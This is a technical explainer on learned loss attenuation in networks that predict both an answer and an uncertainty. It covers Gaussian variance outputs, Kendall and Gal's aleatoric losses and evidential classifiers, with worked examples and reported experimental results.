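# Learned loss attenuation: how a network can lower its training loss by reporting uncertainty, and whether that uncertainty reflects what it does not know

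## Background: networks that predict an answer and an uncertainty

In learned loss attenuation, a neural network can reduce a training example's contribution to the loss by reporting more uncertainty about that example. This occurs in networks that output both a prediction, such as a distance or a class label, and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. Kendall and Gal (2017) named the effect in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) claimed in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* that it also occurs in evidential classifiers, which output an amount of evidence for each class.

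Engineers want an uncertainty output because it is hard to tell from an ordinary network's output when the network is wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows an image classifier that wrongly labels one test photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%. A driver-assistance system or a diagnostic tool could hand such cases to a person if its uncertainty rises when it is likely to be wrong.

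### Loss, gradient and residual

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. In supervised learning, the training data are pairs of an input and a target. A loss function turns each prediction and its target into a number that is low when the prediction is good. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over the training pairs small. That average is a proxy for the loss on future inputs, which nobody can compute in advance.

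The search proceeds by gradient descent. The gradient records, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each step moves the weights the opposite way, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) sets out:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which controls the step size. A small step changes the loss by roughly $-\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$, which is never positive, so the loss falls until the gradient reaches zero. A step that is too large can overshoot. In practice, programmers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes the path noisier but doesn't change the principle.

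This procedure adjusts the weights to lower the loss, regardless of why the loss falls. If raising one of the network's outputs would lower the loss, the gradient update tends to change the weights so that the output rises. The same rule applies whether the designer intends that output as the answer or as an estimate of uncertainty.

The usual loss for a network that predicts a quantity is the squared residual. The residual is the target minus the prediction. If a network predicts that a bus journey will take 27 minutes and it takes 30, the residual is 3 and the loss is 9. If the network outputs only a prediction, it can reduce this loss only by moving the prediction closer to 30.

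### A second output for the variance

In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, opened a second way. They treated each target as a draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution whose mean and variance both depend on the input, and added an output unit to the network for the variance. Noise whose size varies with the input in this manner is called heteroscedastic. The loss is the negative log probability that the predicted distribution assigns to the target. For one example with residual $r$ and predicted variance $\sigma^2$ it comes to

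$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma^2 + \ln 2\pi\right]$$

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. In the bus example, with a residual of 3 and a predicted variance of 1, the other two terms give a loss of 4.5. A better prediction, with a residual of 2, lowers the loss to 2. Keeping the original prediction but raising the variance to 9 lowers it more, to about 1.6. Raising the variance too far increases the loss again because the logarithm grows with the variance. At a variance of 100, the loss is about 2.3. On a journey that the network predicts to within 0.1 minutes, the loss is about 1.1 with a variance of 9 and almost zero with a variance of 1.

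The data contain no target for the variance, and Nix and Weigend remark that maximising the likelihood "invents" one. Their update rules show that this target is the squared residual. The variance output changes in proportion to $r^2 - \sigma^2$, so it rises when the squared residual exceeds the predicted variance and falls when it is smaller. The prediction changes in proportion to $r/\sigma^2$. For the same residual, an example with a predicted variance of 9 changes the prediction one-ninth as much as it would with a variance of 1. Nix and Weigend called this "weighted regression", in which examples the network can fit well have more influence on training than those with a large predicted error.

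Nix and Weigend also saw a problem with training the variance output from the start. Early in training, almost every residual is large because the network has learned little. If the variance output is already active, the network treats examples with large errors as noisy, which reduces their influence on training, and it may never learn them. Nix and Weigend therefore trained in three phases. They first fitted the prediction alone with squared error. They then froze it and fitted the variance to its squared residuals, using a different half of the data so that an overfitted prediction would not make the errors look too small. Finally, they trained everything together on the full loss.

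In the first of their two experiments, they generated 1,000 training points from a known curve with known, input-dependent noise. On 100,000 fresh points, the squared error, as a fraction of the targets' overall variance, fell from 0.593 after the first phase to 0.570 after the third, close to the 0.563 that the true curve would give. Most of the improvement came where the noise was low, and accuracy fell slightly where it was high. In this experiment, the variance output approximated the variance of the noise.

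The second experiment used measurements of a laser's fluctuating intensity. The only noise Nix and Weigend identified in these data was rounding error from the recording equipment, which was at most half a unit and roughly constant. But the predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.5 to nearly 7. Nearly all of that range came from places where the network fitted the series badly, and Nix and Weigend interpreted the output as an estimate of noise and misfit combined. The estimate was usable but rough. On the evaluation points, its correlation with the size of the errors was 0.37, and 63% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected for a Gaussian.

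### Noise and ignorance

Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty from noise or ambiguity in the data aleatoric, and uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin with better than even odds, and watching another thousand tosses will not help. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would remove that uncertainty. The practical test is how the uncertainty changes with more data of the same kind. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both types in classifiers, the epistemic part should shrink as training examples accumulate, while the aleatoric part should remain.

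The words "of the same kind" matter because two classes may overlap when the data record one feature of each object, yet separate cleanly once someone measures a second. Uncertainty that was irreducible with one feature is then reducible, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty holds only once the inputs, possible outputs and family of models are fixed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and argues that the literature uses the two words for several quantities that can differ. For instance, the spread of the data can differ from the spread a model would still predict after unlimited training data, since the model can be wrong about the data. The complaint seems fair, but whether uncertainty shrinks with more data remains the clearest test available. By that test, the variance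 in the laser experiment was largely epistemic, even though it came from an output designed to represent noise.

### From class probabilities to evidence

Classifiers raise the same problem in another form. A standard classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class and passes the scores through the softmax function,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which makes them positive and makes them sum to one, so that they can serve as class probabilities. With two classes, an output of (0.5, 0.5) fits the coin and it fits "kichwa" equally well. The softmax adds a difficulty of its own, since only the differences between scores affect the result. Scores of (1, 1) and (8, 8) both give (0.5, 0.5), and whatever the larger scores might have recorded about the strength of support for the two classes is gone.

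A better network would not solve this problem, because the same probability can describe different states of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Before any tosses, the probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins, since the possible values for the second coin average to 0.5. After three heads in a row, the probability of a fourth is still 0.5 for the fair coin but has risen to 0.8 for the other.

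A model can express the difference only by outputting a distribution over probabilities, called a second-order prediction. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over the ways to divide a total probability of one among $K$ classes. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. It is uniform when every parameter equals 1 and concentrates around its mean as the parameters grow. The unknown coin starts at parameters (1, 1), and each toss adds one to the parameter for the side that came up. After three heads, the parameters are (4, 1) and the mean probability of heads is the 0.8 above.

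Sensoy and colleagues built their classifier on this arithmetic. They replaced the softmax with a function that only keeps the outputs from going negative, and read each output as the evidence $e_k$ for a class. The remaining definitions follow from that:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

$S$ is the concentration, which equals the total evidence plus the number of classes. The belief in class $k$ is $b_k$, and $u$ is the vacuity, the share of belief not assigned to any class. The beliefs and the vacuity sum to one. The scheme comes from subjective logic, a calculus of opinions under incomplete evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) explains that every opinion of this form in this logic corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution.

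Sensoy and colleagues work through an example with ten classes. With no evidence, all ten Dirichlet parameters equal 1, so the concentration is 10 and the vacuity is 10/10 = 1, which they describe as "I do not know". Suppose that after some training the network assigns a belief of 0.8 to the first class and 0 to the others, which leaves a vacuity of 0.2. Since $u = K/S$, the concentration is $S = 10/0.2 = 50$, and the evidence for the first class is $0.8 \times 50 = 40$. The Dirichlet parameters are therefore 41 for the first class and 1 for each of the other nine. The mean, $\alpha_k/S$, gives ordinary class probabilities of 0.82 for the first class and 0.02 for each of the others.

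Vacuity distinguishes the two situations that the softmax could not. With two classes, evidence of (0, 0) gives a vacuity $u$ of 1, and evidence of (999, 999) gives a vacuity of 0.001. The mean is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, but the standard deviation of the probability of heads is about 0.29 in the first and about 0.01 in the second. On the evidential reading, the first case corresponds to the person who knows no Swahili, and the second to someone who has watched many tosses of the coin. Sensoy and colleagues therefore present $u$ as the epistemic uncertainty of a classification, as does *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning.

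An older way to estimate epistemic uncertainty relies on the disagreement of several models. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, justified doing this with a single network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is left on afterwards, so that repeated passes over one input give a spread of answers. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, instead trained several networks from different random starting weights and combined their predictions. In such an ensemble of Gaussian networks, the variance of the combined prediction is the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means, and the second term measures disagreement. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of ignorance. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs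 Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty identified unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty did. But the members of an ensemble train separately, and no member can lower its own loss by disagreeing with the others.

A network with an uncertainty output can lower its loss by adjusting that output. In the coin example, evidence is a count, so three heads add three, but in an evidential network it is a number produced by the last layer. The training labels give the right class but not the right amount of evidence, just as the targets in Nix and Weigend's data gave no variances. In both designs the loss alone shapes the uncertainty, which leaves open what the reported uncertainty represents.

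## The likelihood view: attenuation as the right treatment of noisy data

According to Kendall and Gal, the variance output represents noise in the data, and a network that shrinks the loss on noisy examples is treating them correctly. They worked on two computer vision tasks, estimating the distance to every point in a photograph and labelling every pixel with the kind of object it shows. Some pixels are harder than others for any network. A featureless wall gives few clues to its distance, while a textured scene with strong vanishing lines gives many. Squared error penalizes a one-metre error equally in both cases, even if no amount of training could remove the error on the wall.

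### The loss on a single example

For a pixel with residual $r$ and predicted variance $\sigma^2$, Kendall and Gal use the Gaussian loss without its constant term, and average it over all pixels:

$$L = \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$$

For the bus journey with a residual of 3, the residual term and the log term trade off as follows.

| Predicted variance | Residual term | Log term | Loss |
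|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.00 | −1.15 | 43.85 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 0.00 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.82 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| 25 | 0.18 | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.35 |

As Nix and Weigend's update rules implied, the loss is lowest where the variance equals the squared residual, unless the residual is zero. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), a paper on regression with unevenly distributed targets, derives it by holding the residual fixed and differentiating with respect to the variance:

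$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - r^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

The derivative is negative while the variance is below $r^2$ and positive above it, so the only minimum is at $\sigma^2 = r^2$. Putting that value back into the loss gives

$$L_{\min} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \ln |r|$$

With the variance fixed at 1, a residual of 3 gives a loss of 4.5, a residual of 30 gives 450 and a residual of 300 gives 45,000. With the variance that minimizes the loss for each residual, the losses are about 1.6, 3.9 and 6.2. A tenfold increase in the error then adds only 2.3 to the loss, so one outlier can no longer dominate the average. Kendall and Gal compare the effect to robust regression, a family of methods that limit the influence of outliers.

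As the residual approaches zero, $\ln |r|$ falls without limit, so the network can keep lowering its loss by reporting ever smaller variances on examples it fits almost exactly. Englesson, Mehrpanah and Azizpour (2023), in *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise*, point out that a learned variance increases the contribution of examples with small residuals as well as reducing that of examples with large ones. They set a minimum variance of $\lambda^2$. For residuals smaller than $\lambda$, the best variance is this minimum, and the residual term becomes squared error divided by a constant. Attenuation then starts only at residuals above $\lambda$.

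In practice, Kendall and Gal's network outputs $s = \ln \sigma^2$ instead of the variance, and the loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}r^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s$. Any value of $s$ gives a positive variance, and the computation never divides by zero.

### Why the loss contains a logarithm

Without the log term, the network could bring its loss to zero by predicting infinite variance everywhere. The log term prevents this by increasing the loss as the variance grows. In Kendall and Gal's words, "The model can learn to ignore the data - but is penalised for that". Whether a higher variance lowers the total loss depends on the residual. Raising the variance from 1 to 9 always adds 1.1 to the log term. For a residual of 3, it removes 4.0 from the residual term, so the loss falls. For a residual of 0.5, it removes only 0.11, so the loss rises from 0.125 to 1.11.

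A designer could have added a penalty of this kind by hand. Kendall and Gal stress that they did not, and that attenuation is a consequence of the probabilistic interpretation of the model. The argument is short. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ assigns the following density to a target at distance $r$ from its mean:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The area under the curve must equal one, so a curve three times as wide has a peak one-third as high. The factor $1/\sigma$ accounts for this, and its negative logarithm is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$. A prediction that spreads probability more widely assigns less of it to outcomes near the predicted mean, so it scores worse when the target lands there.

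The derivation also determines what a reported variance means. If a designer multiplied the log term by ten, the loss would still shrink large residuals and discourage uncertainty, but its minimum would move to $\sigma^2 = r^2/10$, and a reported variance of 9 would go with a squared error of 90. The likelihood prevents this by fixing the weight of the log term. Englesson and colleagues draw a similar contrast with methods that weight each training example directly. Such methods need to stop all the weights from going to zero, and their designers typically design an extra term to do this.

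In their own experiments, Kendall and Gal replaced the normal distribution with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its loss, without the constant, is $|r|/b + \ln b$, where $b$ is a predicted scale. This loss is smallest at $b = |r|$, where it equals $1 + \ln |r|$, so the growth is again logarithmic. They chose the Laplace distribution because absolute errors usually gave better results than squared errors on regression tasks in vision.

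Young, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Heteroscedastic Count Regression with Deep Double Poisson Networks*, turned the idea into a formal definition. They work on predicting counts, such as the number of people in a photograph. Let $\hat\mu$ be the prediction, $y$ the target and $\hat\phi$ the predicted dispersion, meaning the spread of the predicted distribution. A loss has learnable attenuation if it can take the form

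$$L(\hat\mu, \hat\phi) = d(\hat\phi) + a(\hat\phi)\,\rho(\hat\mu, y)$$

Here $d$ is the dispersion penalty, which must grow without limit as the dispersion grows, and $a$ is the attenuation factor, which must shrink to zero. The residual penalty $\rho$ must be zero when the prediction equals the target and positive otherwise. In the Gaussian loss, the dispersion is the variance, so $d = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$, $a = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ and $\rho = r^2$. Young and colleagues prove that under this definition the ratio $a\rho/d$ tends to zero as the dispersion grows. For the bus journey, the residual term is about 46% of the log term at a variance of 9 and about 2% at a variance of 100, where the example's loss hardly depends on how wrong the prediction was.

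The definition excludes some familiar losses. A network that predicts a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, outputs one number as both mean and variance, so it cannot raise the variance without also raising its prediction. Young and colleagues' network predicts a Double Poisson distribution, whose spread can vary separately from its mean, and they prove that its loss meets the definition. In predicting how many days patients would stay in hospital, the mean absolute error was 0.66 for the Poisson network, 0.60 for a Gaussian network and 0.50 for theirs. They attribute part of the Poisson network's weakness to its limited ability to discount outliers. In counting people in photographs, however, the Poisson network's error was 1.10, lower than the Gaussian network's 1.22 and the basic Double Poisson network's 1.14. The ability to attenuate therefore does not guarantee a more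 accurate prediction.

A loss can meet the definition even if its dispersion doesn't measure noise. For example, the Gaussian loss still meets it when the log term is multiplied by ten, but the variance that minimizes the loss is then ten times too small. Evidential classifiers have no separate dispersion output, so whether the term "attenuation" fits them needs its own argument.

### What the variance output can respond to

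Kendall and Gal say that the network can learn to attenuate the effect of erroneous labels. But the variance output is a function of the input, so to discount a bad target, the network has to predict from the input that the residual will be large. The formula for a single example doesn't show this limit. By contrast, a conventional robust loss works on the residual itself, so it can discount one bad target wherever it occurs.

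Suppose ten training photographs look so alike that the network gives them all the same prediction and the same variance. Nine have a residual of 1, and the tenth has a residual of 9 because of a measurement error. The variance that minimises their total loss is the average squared residual, which is (9 × 1 + 81)/10 = 9. Raising the variance from 1 to 9 divides every example's residual term by 9, so the bad example's term falls from 40.5 to 4.5 and each good example's term falls from 0.5 to about 0.06.

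Attenuation is sensible if large errors occur on inputs the network can recognise. Kendall and Gal found high predicted uncertainty for distant surfaces, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another, all of which commonly make it hard to estimate depth from a single image. If the errors are random, however, nothing in the image distinguishes the bad examples, so the network must either raise the variance for all examples or memorise which training images have wrong targets.

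### Attenuation for classifiers

A class label leaves no numerical residual to divide by a variance. Kendall and Gal therefore moved the noise one step back, to the scores that enter the softmax, which are also called logits. The procedure for one pixel has four steps:

1. The network outputs a mean score $f_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each class $k$.
2. The program draws $T$ sets of random numbers $\epsilon_{k,t}$ from a standard normal distribution and forms the noisy scores $z_{k,t} = f_k + \sigma_k\,\epsilon_{k,t}$.
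3. It passes each set of noisy scores through the softmax, which gives $T$ vectors of class probabilities.
4. It averages the $T$ probabilities for the labelled class $c$ and takes the negative logarithm of the average.

$$L = -\ln \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{e^{z_{c,t}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{k,t}}}\right]$$

The sampling approximates an integral that has no known exact solution. It adds little computation because the program runs the image through the network once and repeats only the last, fast part of the calculation.

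Suppose a pixel has two possible classes with mean scores of 4 and 0, and its label is the second class. Without noise, the second class gets a probability of 0.018 and the loss is 4.0. If both scores have a standard deviation of 4, the second class scores higher in some draws, so its average probability rises to about 0.25 and the loss falls to about 1.4. If the label had been the first class, the same noise would have lowered its probability from 0.98 to 0.75 and raised the loss from 0.02 to 0.29. Uncertainty is therefore penalised here too, even though the formula contains no log-variance term, because it raises the loss on pixels where the mean scores favour the correct class.

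But this penalty is bounded. In the two-class example, if the noise on both scores grows without limit, the average probability tends to one-half and the loss to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whichever label is correct. The classification loss therefore does not meet Young and colleagues' definition, which requires a dispersion penalty that grows without limit. Some designers have thought the built-in penalty too small. *UDF-GMA* (2025), which presents a classifier for general movement assessment, adds a penalty of $e^{\sigma^2} - 1$ to a classification loss with a learned variance, on the ground that the network may otherwise find a "shortcut" early in training by raising its uncertainty and ignoring the data. This added penalty is not derived from a likelihood, so Kendall and Gal's defence of the log term does not extend to it.

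Englesson and colleagues also concluded that the classification version attenuates the loss by letting the network add noise that raises its average confidence in the given label, whereas the regression loss divides the residual directly by the variance. To bring the regression behaviour to classification, they converted each label into a target vector of scores and applied the Gaussian loss to the difference between that vector and the predicted scores. They then trained networks on images with deliberately corrupted labels and measured accuracy on clean test images.

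On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they redrew 40% of the training labels at random. Test accuracy was 56.6% with plain cross-entropy, the usual classification loss with no variance output. It was 58.5% with Kendall and Gal's version and 81.4% with the new loss. With error-prone labels from human annotators, the figures were 59.0%, 58.9% and 74.3%, in the same order. Kendall and Gal's version gave almost no protection from bad labels, while the new loss, which is closer to the regression formula, gave a good deal. Such protection doesn't require attenuation, since generalized cross-entropy, a robust loss that doesn't predict variance, reached 84.7% and 77.5% on the two tests.

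The new loss did relatively better when the corruption followed a pattern, such as cats labelled as dogs. Englesson and colleagues explain that the best variance depends on the residual, which depends on the label. The network can therefore set the variance well only if it can predict the wrong label. It can't predict random labels, so it has to memorise them.

Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, tested whether a learned variance identifies wrong labels in federated learning, where several clients train a shared network without pooling their data. In some of the ten clients, they gave between 20% and 60% of the images a randomly chosen wrong label, which stayed fixed throughout training. They then measured how often a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher predicted variance than a randomly chosen clean image from the same client. Chance would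 give 0.5. The learned variance scored between 0.49 and 0.50 on two image datasets, while the ordinary loss on the supplied label scored 0.85 and 0.95.

Scott and colleagues train with a variant of the 2017 loss that merges the learned variance with a dropout estimate and adds plain cross-entropy, so their result does not settle how the original loss behaves. But their explanation, that the variance depends on the image and changing a label does not change the image, applies to any variance output. The claim about erroneous labels holds for errors that can be predicted from the input, and the experiments give little reason to extend it to random errors.

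### Does attenuation make predictions more accurate?

If attenuation is the right treatment of noisy data, networks that use it should predict better. Kendall and Gal reported improvements of 1 to 3% over networks that model no uncertainty, enough to set new records on several benchmarks in 2017. The individual results are modest and somewhat mixed.

Kendall and Gal scored pixel labelling by the percentage overlap between the predicted and true regions. On CamVid, a set of road scenes with 367 training images, the baseline scored 67.1, attenuation 67.4, dropout (their method for epistemic uncertainty) 67.2, and both together 67.5. On NYUv2, a harder set of indoor scenes with 40 classes, the baseline scored 36.5, attenuation 37.1, dropout 36.7, and both together 37.3. Attenuation helped more than dropout on both datasets, which Kendall and Gal took as a sign that large datasets had already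 removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. Their tables give one figure per model with no spread across training runs, and a difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

The largest gain came in estimating depth on Make3D, a set of 400 training images with distances from a laser scanner. Attenuation lowered the average relative error by 11%, from 0.167 to 0.149. But the root-mean-square error rose slightly, from 3.92 to 3.93, and was 4.08 with both kinds of uncertainty. Root-mean-square error gives extra weight to the largest errors, which attenuation allows the network to discount. This is what one would expect if the network gave up some accuracy on the hardest pixels to fit the others better, though the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

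Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, gave three existing forecasting networks a second output for the scale of the error and tested them on electricity prices in five markets. The extra output lowered the error in 28 of 30 comparisons, and the average squared error fell by 2.6% to 16.5%, depending on the network. Cataldo retuned the modified networks but kept the published settings for the originals, which could have favoured the modified ones. However, for the one network he checked, the average gain survived without retuning.

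It is less clear that attenuation produced these gains. For the two networks with a Gaussian loss, Cataldo modified the loss to weaken the effect of the variance on the gradient of the mean. The largest improvement came from the third network, which used an unmodified Laplace loss. Cataldo also notes that Stirn and colleagues found in 2023 that predicting a variance made point predictions worse in four smaller networks, none of them built for forecasting time series. On present evidence, the method often improves accuracy as a side effect, but the likelihood does not guarantee it.

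The approach remains in use in computer vision. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs. Like the earlier model VGGT, it trains its depth output with a predicted "aleatoric uncertainty" and a log term. In both models the predicted uncertainty works as a confidence, so the loss multiplies the error by it, and the log term keeps it from falling to zero. The loss also includes errors in the slope of the depth map, and the designers choose the weight of the log term themselves. Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, accordingly describe VGGT's loss as a heuristic rather than one derived from a likelihood.

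Hillemann and colleagues examined VGGT's uncertainty on 15 scenes from a benchmark not used in its training. They counted a reconstructed point as inaccurate if it was at least a millimetre off, and as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median. VGGT can produce the points in two ways. With the better one, 61.2% of the inaccurate points were uncertain, and with the other, 53.9% were. If the uncertainty were unrelated to the errors, the figure would be about 50%.

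One of their scenes shows how such a failure can arise. VGGT reported high uncertainty at the windows of a miniature building, even though its reconstruction there was only slightly less accurate than average. Hillemann and colleagues suspect that the network had learned in training that windows are hard to reconstruct, but the miniature had no real glass. The output apparently reflected how difficult things that look like windows had been in the training data, which is all the loss trains it to reflect, and so it was too high for these windows.

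### Attenuation and missing data

Kendall and Gal state that attenuation does not capture epistemic uncertainty, which reflects what a network has not learned, because "epistemic uncertainty is a property of the model and not of the data". They estimated it using dropout, with 50 passes per image. In one of their road scenes, the network failed to mark out a footpath, and the dropout estimate was high there while the aleatoric estimate from attenuation was not.

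They trained on a quarter, a half and all of each dataset to see which uncertainty shrinks with more data. They also ran some of the trained networks on NYUv2, whose indoor scenes differ from the outdoor scenes used in training. In the table, the aleatoric column gives variance for depth and entropy, a measure of how evenly the class probabilities are spread, for segmentation. The epistemic column gives variance for both tasks, with the segmentation values in thousandths.

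| Task | Training data | Test data | Accuracy measure | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | error 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth | Half of Make3D | Make3D | error 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | Make3D | error 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |
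| Segmentation | Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | overlap 57.2 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Segmentation | Half of CamVid | CamVid | overlap 62.9 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| Segmentation | All of CamVid | CamVid | overlap 67.5 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Segmentation | Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Segmentation | All of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The depth results fit the theory well. With four times as much training data, epistemic variance on Make3D fell from 7.73 to 2.78, while aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. On the indoor images, epistemic variance was much higher and aleatoric variance slightly lower than on Make3D.

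The aleatoric variance may have stayed steady for another reason. The loss pulls the variance towards the squared residuals on the training images, and a network with few training images may fit them as closely as a network with many but do worse on new ones. On the Make3D test images, the network trained on a quarter of the data had about 1.5 times the error of the network trained on all of it, but reported nearly the same aleatoric variance. Nix and Weigend had guarded against a related problem by fitting the variance to a separate half of their data. The Make3D result supports Kendall and Gal's warning that the variance output does not respond to missing data. It is weaker support for the claim that the output measures noise, because a variance that only matched the training residuals could also have stayed steady.

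Kendall and Gal's summary, that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for examples unlike the training data, is true of their depth results but not of their segmentation results. The network trained on all of CamVid had an average aleatoric entropy of 0.111 on road scenes and 0.264 on indoor scenes. It seems more likely that the class probabilities spread out because the images were unfamiliar than because indoor scenes are more ambiguous. The network had learned only the classes of a road-scene dataset, and much of what a room contains has no correct label among them, so it is hard to say what label noise would mean there. The dropout estimate was still much more sensitive, rising almost ninefold between the road and indoor scenes while the aleatoric entropy rose by a factor of 2.4.

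Kendall and Gal removed the most uncertain pixels step by step and measured accuracy on those that remained. Accuracy improved with each removal, and the curves were very similar for a network that modelled only aleatoric uncertainty and one that modelled only epistemic uncertainty. They suggest that when a network models just one of the two, that one "attempts to compensate" for the absence of the other. Modelling aleatoric uncertainty alone takes less computation, since the variance output adds almost none, while 50 dropout passes can make a network 50 times slower. By Kendall and Gal's account, a high variance from such a network may reflect noise in the data or something the network has failed to learn.

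## The evidential view: withheld evidence as an admission of ignorance

Kendall and Gal ran every image through their network 50 times with dropout to estimate what it had not learned. Sensoy and colleagues aimed to get such an estimate from a single pass, without sampling, an ensemble or examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Their network can also output zero evidence for every class to indicate "I do not know", an output that a softmax classifier lacks.

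Reading the outputs as evidence relies on an analogy with counting coin tosses. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) develop the analogy in Bayesian terms in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. An ordinary Bayesian update adds one to a Dirichlet parameter for each observation. A generalised update adds a chosen number $\tau$ instead, so one observation can count for more or less than one. They argue that an evidential network's outputs are scaled counts, and that the network learns how many to add for each input and how to divide them among the classes. If so, a photograph with many features that appeared with one label in training should get a lot of evidence, and a photograph with no such features should get little.

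### A loss with an error term and a variance term

Training has to produce this behaviour from class labels alone. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network output fixed class probabilities $p_k$, its squared error would be $\sum_k (y_k - p_k)^2$. An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over those probabilities, so Sensoy and colleagues average the squared error over that distribution. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, which splits the loss into two terms:

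$$L = \underbrace{\sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{\hat p_k (1 - \hat p_k)}{S + 1}}_{\text{variance}}, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

The error term compares the mean class probabilities with the label. The variance term measures how widely the Dirichlet distribution spreads around that mean. For a given mean, the variance term shrinks as the concentration $S$ grows.

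Sensoy and colleagues also considered two logarithmic losses. One reduces to $-\ln \hat p_j$ for the correct class $j$, which is ordinary cross-entropy on the mean. They chose squared error because the other two produced "excessively high belief masses" and less stable results in their experiments. They left the theoretical explanation to future work.

Suppose there are two classes and class 1 is correct. The network can assign eight units of evidence to the wrong class, none to either class, or eight to the correct class.

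| Evidence | Mean probability of class 1 | Vacuity | Error term | Variance term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 8) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.62 | 0.016 | 1.64 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.67 |
| (8, 0) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.04 |

Withholding evidence gives a much lower loss than being confidently wrong and a much higher loss than being confidently right. If the only options are to put eight units of evidence on one class or to report none, reporting none gives the lower average loss when the chosen class would be right less than about 61% of the time. On such ambiguous inputs, however, a large amount of evidence split between the classes gives an even lower loss.

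### What the three propositions establish

Sensoy and colleagues support their choice of loss with three propositions about a single training example.

Proposition 1 states that, for every class, the variance term is smaller than the error term whenever the Dirichlet parameter is at least 1, as it always is in their design. They take this to mean that the loss prioritises fitting the data over reducing the variance. The inequality is correct, but it compares the sizes of the terms, whereas training follows their gradients. If the network multiplies all its Dirichlet parameters by the same factor, the mean and the error term stay the same and only the variance term changes. The gradient in that direction therefore comes entirely from the variance term, which shrinks as evidence increases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* describes a later variant, Relaxed-EDL,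 whose designers dropped the variance term to reduce overconfidence.

Proposition 2 states that the error term falls when the network adds evidence for the correct class and rises when it removes some. The derivative shows why. With $j$ as the correct class, the error term equals $1 - 2\hat p_j + \sum_k \hat p_k^2$. Raising $\alpha_j$ increases the share of class $j$ and lowers the shares of all the others in proportion, which gives

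$$\frac{\partial L^{\text{err}}}{\partial \alpha_j} = \frac{2}{S}\left(2\hat p_j - 1 - \sum_k \hat p_k^2\right)$$

The sum of squares is at least $\hat p_j^2$, so the bracket is at most $-(1-\hat p_j)^2$, which is always negative.

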